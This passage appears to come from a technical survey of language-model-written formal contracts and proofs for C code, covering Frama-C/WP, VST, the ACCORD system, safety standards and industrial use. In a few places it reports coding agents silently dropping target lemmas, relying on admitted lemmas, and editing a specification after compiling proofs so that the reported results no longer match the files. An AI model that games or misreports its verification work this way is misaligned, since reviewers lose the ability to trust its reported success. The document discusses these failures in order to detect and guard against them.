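Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to review its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that failed the tests (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed (8%). A different model might not make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the specifications, but the experiment did not include one.

Wang and Sun's alignment check did better. An expert reviewed all 298 proved contracts without seeing the check's decisions and also rejected 51. The check had accepted four of those 51 (8%), and all four contradicted the requirement. Its task was easier, though, because it could accept a contract that covered only one branch and did not have to detect every omission.

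People also miss weak contracts. In one Dafny benchmark, DafnyCert showed that 51 contracts were weak, and human annotators had labeled 19 of them strong. A few of those labels may be defensible if the written task allowed several answers. A reviewer will probably spot a weak contract more easily with a concrete counterexample, such as a body that fills the array with `hi`, than from the contract alone.

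A model that writes a contract without seeing the code cannot copy a bug directly from it. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, inferred contracts for Python functions from names, signatures and documentation, and found that the contracts could generally distinguish buggy programs from correct ones. Asking for preconditions as well as postconditions reduced false alarms. For example, without the precondition `n > 1`, a verifier reported a bug at `n = 1` in a correct function that returns the largest prime factor of `n`. In C, as the contest programs showed, hiding the code sharply lowers the full-proof rate because a model cannot annotate loops it has not seen. A developer can avoid some of that drop by settling the contract before showing the model the code, then letting it add only loop annotations.

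### When a weak postcondition is enough

Much of this matters less if the aim is only to rule out runtime errors. C defines which operations are errors, and `-wp-rte` generates the checks from the code, so a model cannot remove the check on the write to `a[i]` by writing a weaker postcondition. If it deletes `capped` from `clamp_all`, WP can still prove that every memory access is safe. A body that overwrites the array with `hi` would be just as safe, which is enough for this purpose.

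A postcondition too weak to keep a caller safe also shows up in the proof, because the caller's runtime check stays unproved. Contracts can therefore leave out most of a program's behavior and still be useful. Preguss's contracts specified far less than SpecSyn's, yet WP proved slightly more runtime-error targets with them.

The argument does not apply to preconditions. A precondition that no input can satisfy makes every runtime check provable, and a narrow one such as `size == 1` excludes inputs that could cause an error. Within a program, WP catches this at calls that violate the precondition. If only outside code calls a function, a person has to compare its preconditions with the inputs the program will receive.

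## Using generated contracts as evidence in software assurance

The person who decides whether a program is safe to release often did not write its contracts or run the verifier. Developers can present their evidence to that person as an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system meets its requirements. A machine-checked proof can support some steps of the argument but not all of them. For example, the claim that `clamp_all` works correctly and safely in a particular product rests on several narrower claims:

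| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The function's code meets its contract | Proof |
| Every call in the program satisfies the precondition | Proof, if the callers are verified too |
| The contract expresses what the product needs | Human review, supported by tests |
| Functions without available code meet their assumed contracts | Documentation, tests or the supplier's own proof |
| The compiled program behaves like the C source | A verified compiler, or tests of the compiled program |

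WP can establish only the claims in the first two rows. A full-proof rate gives no information about the others.

### What a proof leaves to trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything that could be wrong even though the verifier reports success. With Frama-C/WP, it includes the parser, the goal generator, the simplifier Qed and the solvers. VST's developers have proved its rules sound in Rocq, so VST users have to trust less code, mainly Rocq's small proof checker, the kernel.

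The kernel accepts a proof that relies on an unproved lemma if that lemma ends with the command `Admitted`. Kan and colleagues therefore check their coding agent's work, rejecting admitted proofs and detecting target lemmas that the agent has silently dropped. In the OpenCode run described earlier, the agent's own files had no admitted proofs, but they depended on an admitted lemma in the installed VST library.

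The trusted base also includes the verifier's model of C. VST reasons about Clight, a simplified form of C used by the CompCert compiler. Li and colleagues list four ways in which Clight differs from the C standard. One of them concerns how long local variables exist:

```c
int *p;
{ int x = 7; p = &x; }
return *p;
```

In standard C, `x` no longer exists when the last line reads it, so the behavior is undefined. Clight keeps `x` until the function returns, so it permits the read. Clight also fixes one order of evaluation where the standard allows several, and it does not restrict forming pointers outside an array. It omits the rules about accessing the same memory through different types, so the proofs apply only if the compiler does not use those rules to optimize. GCC's `-fno-strict-aliasing` option turns off such optimizations.

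A proof about source code also relies on the compiler, so some researchers verify the compiled program instead. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a whole Linux process running an x86 program, and argues that working at this level greatly reduces the trusted base. Such a proof still needs an accurate model of the processor and the operating system.

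Bugs can also occur in software that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes random testing of a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests found a buffer overflow in the runtime system of Lean, the language used to write and verify the program.

Only the contracts of entry functions and the assumed contracts of external functions need to be trusted. WP checks every other contract against both the function's body and the calls to that function.

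### What a 95% success rate means for a module

If a tool fully proves 95% of functions, it leaves an average of one function unproved in each 20-function module. If the results for different functions are independent, the chance that it proves a whole module is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Full-proof rate per function | Chance of proving all 20 functions |
|---|---|
| 77% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
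| 99% | 82% |

The 77% in the first row was AutoACSL's best rate for programs that combine loops with pointers or several arrays. A tool would need a success rate of about 99.5% per function to have a 90% chance of proving all 20 functions.

Proof results are probably not independent, because hard functions tend to occur together. Suppose half of all modules contain only easy functions, each with a 99% chance of being proved, and the other half contain only hard ones, each with a 91% chance. The average is still 95%, but the tool fully proves 82% of the easy modules and 15% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. A developer whose module is full of pointer code should expect a rate closer to 15%. Calls also link the results, since one weak contract can block the proofs of several callers.

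In Li and colleagues' experiments, a few functions were much harder to prove than the rest. They ran OpenCode a second time on the 25 hashing functions, with a feature that keeps the agent working toward a goal. It proved 19, but the six left unproven included the functions that compress the data, update the hash and produce the final result. In the four cases where Li and colleagues measured the time per function, the three slowest functions took at least 62% of the time that agents spent on function proofs.

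When a function is left unproved, the developer knows which one it is and can prove it by hand, test it more thoroughly or rewrite it. A false or unfaithful contract is harder to notice because the verifier can report the same success as for a correct one. If 2% of a tool's proved contracts were wrong, a module with 20 proved contracts would have a 33% chance of containing at least one wrong contract. The 2% is only an illustration and may be optimistic, since Wang and Sun's alignment check rejected 17% of VeriGen-C's proved contracts. A repair loop can reduce the number of unproved functions while increasing the risk of false or unfaithful contracts.

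### How ACCORD revises contracts and proofs together

Li and colleagues' ACCORD system produces assurance cases for C libraries. AI agents write the contracts and the VST proofs, and people judge whether the contracts match the requirements.

The agents first work down from callers to callees and describe in English what each function must provide. A person reviews the proposed preconditions, including the uses that each one excludes. After approval, the agents translate the descriptions into formal contracts and try to prove them. When a proof fails, they have three options:

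- If a lemma or a proof technique is missing, they keep the contract and continue with the proof.
- If the contract seems wrong, they look for a counterexample before revising it, then recheck everything that depends on it.
- If the code has a bug, they report it and do not change the contract to hide it.

The function `list_length` counts the elements of a linked list in an `int`. Its first contract allowed lists of any length. The proof failed at `c = c + 1` because the counter could overflow, so the contract needed a precondition that the list has at most `INT_MAX` elements. An agent that proposes such a precondition has to explain why callers should satisfy it and which intended uses it rules out.

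At the end, ACCORD rebuilds the proofs, checks for admitted lemmas and lists the remaining assumptions. A person then compares the final contracts with the approved English descriptions.

### Proved contracts that do not fit together

The new precondition of `list_length` creates a problem for anyone who uses the library:

```c
void client(void) {
  struct list *l = list_new();
  list_push(l, 1);
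  list_push(l, 2);
  list_remove(l, 1);
  int n = list_length(l);
  list_free(l);
}
```

Suppose the postcondition of `list_push` states only that `l` holds some list afterwards. This is true and provable, but it doesn't relate the new list to the old one. `list_remove` has the same weakness. After these calls, the verifier can establish that `l` is a well-formed list but not its length, so it cannot prove the precondition of `list_length`.

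The fix is to state in the contracts what the list contains. `list_push` should guarantee that `l` holds the new value followed by the old elements, and `list_remove` should guarantee that `l` holds the old elements without the first occurrence of the given value. The verifier can then infer that `l` contains only 2 when the client gets its length.

Weak contracts in a program with a `main` function would cause the proof of `main` to fail. A library has no `main`, so every function can pass verification even if the contracts are useless in combination. ACCORD addresses this problem with an interface protocol, which formally describes which calls a client may make and how each call changes the library's state.

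For the list library, the state records which lists exist and what they contain. Each function has a guard, which is the condition for calling it, and a set of possible outcomes. The guard of `list_length` requires that the list exist and have at most `INT_MAX` elements. A permitted sequence of calls looks like this:

| Call | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| `p = list_new()` | `p` holds [] |
| `list_push(p, 1)` | `p` holds [1] |
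| `list_length(p)` | `p` holds [1] |
| `list_remove(p, 1)` | `p` holds [] |
| `list_free(p)` | No lists |

Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition of a function, and let F describe the memory that the call doesn't use. For each call that the protocol permits, ACCORD proves two implications:

- The current state, the guard and any memory the client lends for the call together imply P * F, so the call is allowed.
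- Q * F implies one of the outcomes in the protocol, so the next state is correct.

The weak contract of `list_push` fails the second implication, because "some list" does not imply the specific list that the protocol records.

If these implications hold and every function meets its contract, no client that follows the protocol can cause a runtime error inside the library. Li and colleagues prove this by induction. The state description is true before the first call, and each call that returns makes it true for the next one.

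A protocol that permitted no calls would satisfy the theorem but be useless. ACCORD therefore constructs a sequence of calls that uses every public function and proves that the conditions at each step are satisfiable. The proof does not show that the protocol permits every use the library's designers intended, so the human reviewer has to check that.

### ACCORD's results

ACCORD completed proofs for all 259 functions in seven cases. Three of the cases come from the cryptographic library openHiTLS.

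| Code | Functions | Proved in addition to memory safety | Machine hours | Human review, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 10 | Protocol | 21 | 0.17 |
| Red-black tree with a `main` | 12 | None | 157 | 3.62 |
| Contiki encryption module | 10 | Protocol | 259 | 0.57 |
| Classic McEliece, openHiTLS | 138 | Protocol | up to 966 | 4.00 |
| SHA-256/224, openHiTLS | 25 | Protocol | 215 | 7.29 |
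| ML-DSA signatures, openHiTLS | 55 | Functional correctness | up to 668 | 8.00 |
| Red-black tree without a `main` | 9 | Protocol and functional correctness | up to 408 | 2.00 |

The proofs and specifications for 6,626 lines of C take up about 500,000 lines of Rocq. The agents used 210 billion tokens, excluding ML-DSA, whose records were lost.

The reviews were impressively quick, but they may not have been thorough. The Classic McEliece review took four hours, an average of less than two minutes per function, or 16 minutes if only its 15 public functions are counted. The reviewers were engineers and doctoral students with varying experience of verification. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed omissions or unjustified restrictions.

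One review did find a serious bug, in an earlier version of openHiTLS's code for SLH-DSA signatures. ACCORD had written a precondition that a client must choose an algorithm before calling `SetRandBuf`, which stores a buffer of random data. The proof of `SetRandBuf` did not need this precondition, so the reviewer looked at what it excluded:

```c
Ctx *c = NewCtx();
SetRandBuf(c, v, 0);  /* stores an empty buffer */
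SetAlgId(c, id);      /* changes the expected length to 16 */
GetRandBuf(c);        /* copies 16 bytes from the empty buffer */
```

The library accepts these calls, and if the zero-byte allocation succeeds, the last call reads past the end of the buffer. The developers removed the faulty path in August 2026. Every contract could have been proved with the bug still in place, because the precondition excluded the calls that trigger it.

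A similar problem remains in Classic McEliece. If key generation fails partway, part of the private key can stay uninitialized, and a later call that compares keys may read the uninitialized data. The proof succeeds because the protocol forbids that comparison, but the code still has the defect. A reader who saw only that ACCORD proved all 138 functions would not know about the defect.

ACCORD's guarantees therefore hold only under these conditions:

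- The client satisfies the preconditions, follows the protocol where there is one, and makes one library call at a time.
- External functions, including the memory allocator, meet their assumed contracts.
- The product uses the same source revision, preprocessor settings and x86-64 target, and any rewriting for VST preserved the code's behavior.
- Clight describes the compiled code accurately.

For ML-DSA, the functional proofs establish that key generation and signing, when they succeed, return the same results as the mathematical algorithm in the standard, and that the code accepts a signature only if the algorithm does. The proofs assume that two sampling functions satisfy their contracts, and they do not establish that signing terminates or that the scheme is secure.

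### What safety standards ask for

DO-178C is the main guidance for certifying civil aircraft software, and DO-333 is its formal methods supplement. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation given before DO-333 was released, the supplement applies only when formal results replace some of the testing in the certification evidence.

DO-333's central requirement is that a method be sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true" (quoted in AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*). Under DO-333, applicants should also describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, which for C would include the contracts of external functions. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, says that formal methods can fully satisfy some verification objectives, but others need additional verification.

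Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs about C code for software on the A380, using Caveat, the predecessor of Frama-C. It adds that formal evidence about the executable code needs more justification than evidence about the source. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that the agency commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins because it expected companies to need more help than the DO-333 guidance provides.

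A sound analysis can prove that code meets its contract, but not that the contract is correct. In aviation software, a function's contract can serve as a low-level requirement, and DO-333 includes objectives for reviewing those requirements as well as the code. A contract that a language model derived from the code would be weak evidence in such a review because it may repeat the code's bugs.

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard in the automotive industry. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard's software requirements are general, so companies must adapt them considerably before applying them to code. The standard also mentions control flow and data flow, which an ACSL contract may not restrict. For example, a function can meet its contract and still call another function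 it should not, if the call does not affect any property in the contract.

### Industrial use

Amilon and colleagues tested this on two modules from Scania trucks, a steering fluid monitor and a gearbox controller. People wrote the ACSL contracts for the functions that other software calls. A second kind of contract listed which external functions each module may call and in what order. WP proved all 80 goals for the monitor and all 86 for the controller. Specifying and verifying each module took about two person-weeks, partly because the written requirements for the monitor were poor.

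Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then wrote the modules. WP verified the gearbox controller code in all three reported runs, but reached its 600-second limit in all three runs for the steering fluid monitor. These experiments were preliminary, but the division of work is good for assurance. If people write the entry contracts and models write only the code and the contracts of internal helpers, a model's mistake can make the proof fail but cannot change what the proof establishes.

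Industrial projects in which models write the contracts are at an earlier stage. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, an internship project that generates memory contracts to prepare C code for translation into Rust. OpenAI's o3 produced acceptable contracts for 28 of 31 functions on the first attempt and for 30 (97%) within three attempts. CNnotator checks the contracts by running tests on generated memory states, not by proof, so the 97% is not the share of functions fully proved. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel's WireGuard code with AI and VST, but gives no results yet.

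The largest recent effort, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), avoids writing a contract for every function. Claude proved properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Li and colleagues, the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without crashes or failed assertions, on every input below 64 MB. The property is the same for every test program, so a model cannot weaken it. But the proofs cover only the ways those programs call the libraries, and only code compiled for RISC-V processors.

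### A procedure for accepting generated contracts

None of these projects used model-written contracts to certify a product. A team that wants to rely on such contracts for a release could follow these steps:

1. Freeze the evidence. Record the exact source, headers, compiler options and contracts, along with the versions and settings of the verifier and solvers. Confirm that the code is the same as the code in the product.
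2. Run the proof again from scratch on a different machine, without the agent that wrote it. Check that every expected file and function is present. In OpenCode's longer run, the agent had edited a specification after compiling the proofs, so the 19 proofs it had finished did not necessarily match the final files.
3. List every unproved goal, admitted lemma, axiom and assumed contract, and find out which claims depend on each. As with the X.509 parser, a proved runtime-error goal may depend on an unproved specification goal.
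4. Check the quality of the contracts, using impossible-precondition checks, changed versions of the code and wrong outputs, as described earlier.
5. Have a person who knows the product review the preconditions of the entry functions and all assumptions about external code. For each precondition, the reviewer should ask which calls it excludes, whether a real client could make them, and what the code would do. This is how the SLH-DSA bug came to light.
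6. If the claim is about correct results and not only about safety, have the same person compare the entry functions' postconditions with the requirements.

After any change to the code or a contract, the team should repeat the proofs of the functions that depend on it. The team also needs to review the assumed contracts for an external library when its version changes, even if the calling code stays the same.

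Teams can sometimes remove an assumption from the list by changing the code, for example by adding the check for zero to `scaled`. The reviewer then has less to investigate, and the program is safer if the sensor's manual is wrong.

### Uses that need less evidence

Finding bugs does not require most of these steps, because developers can confirm each suspected bug by reproducing it. A false contract may cause a false alarm or hide a bug, but it does no further harm unless someone treats a successful proof as evidence that the code is correct.

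Generated contracts are useful as assurance evidence even when they begin as guesses. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a function that reads four bytes through a pointer without checking the buffer's length. An agent first proposes the precondition that the pointer is not null. The model checker finds a counterexample, and the agent examines the callers to decide whether the function needs a stronger precondition or the program has a real bug.

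Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a similar use of formal models at Anthropic. A developer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of a software library, and a few short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it does not establish whether the code is correct.
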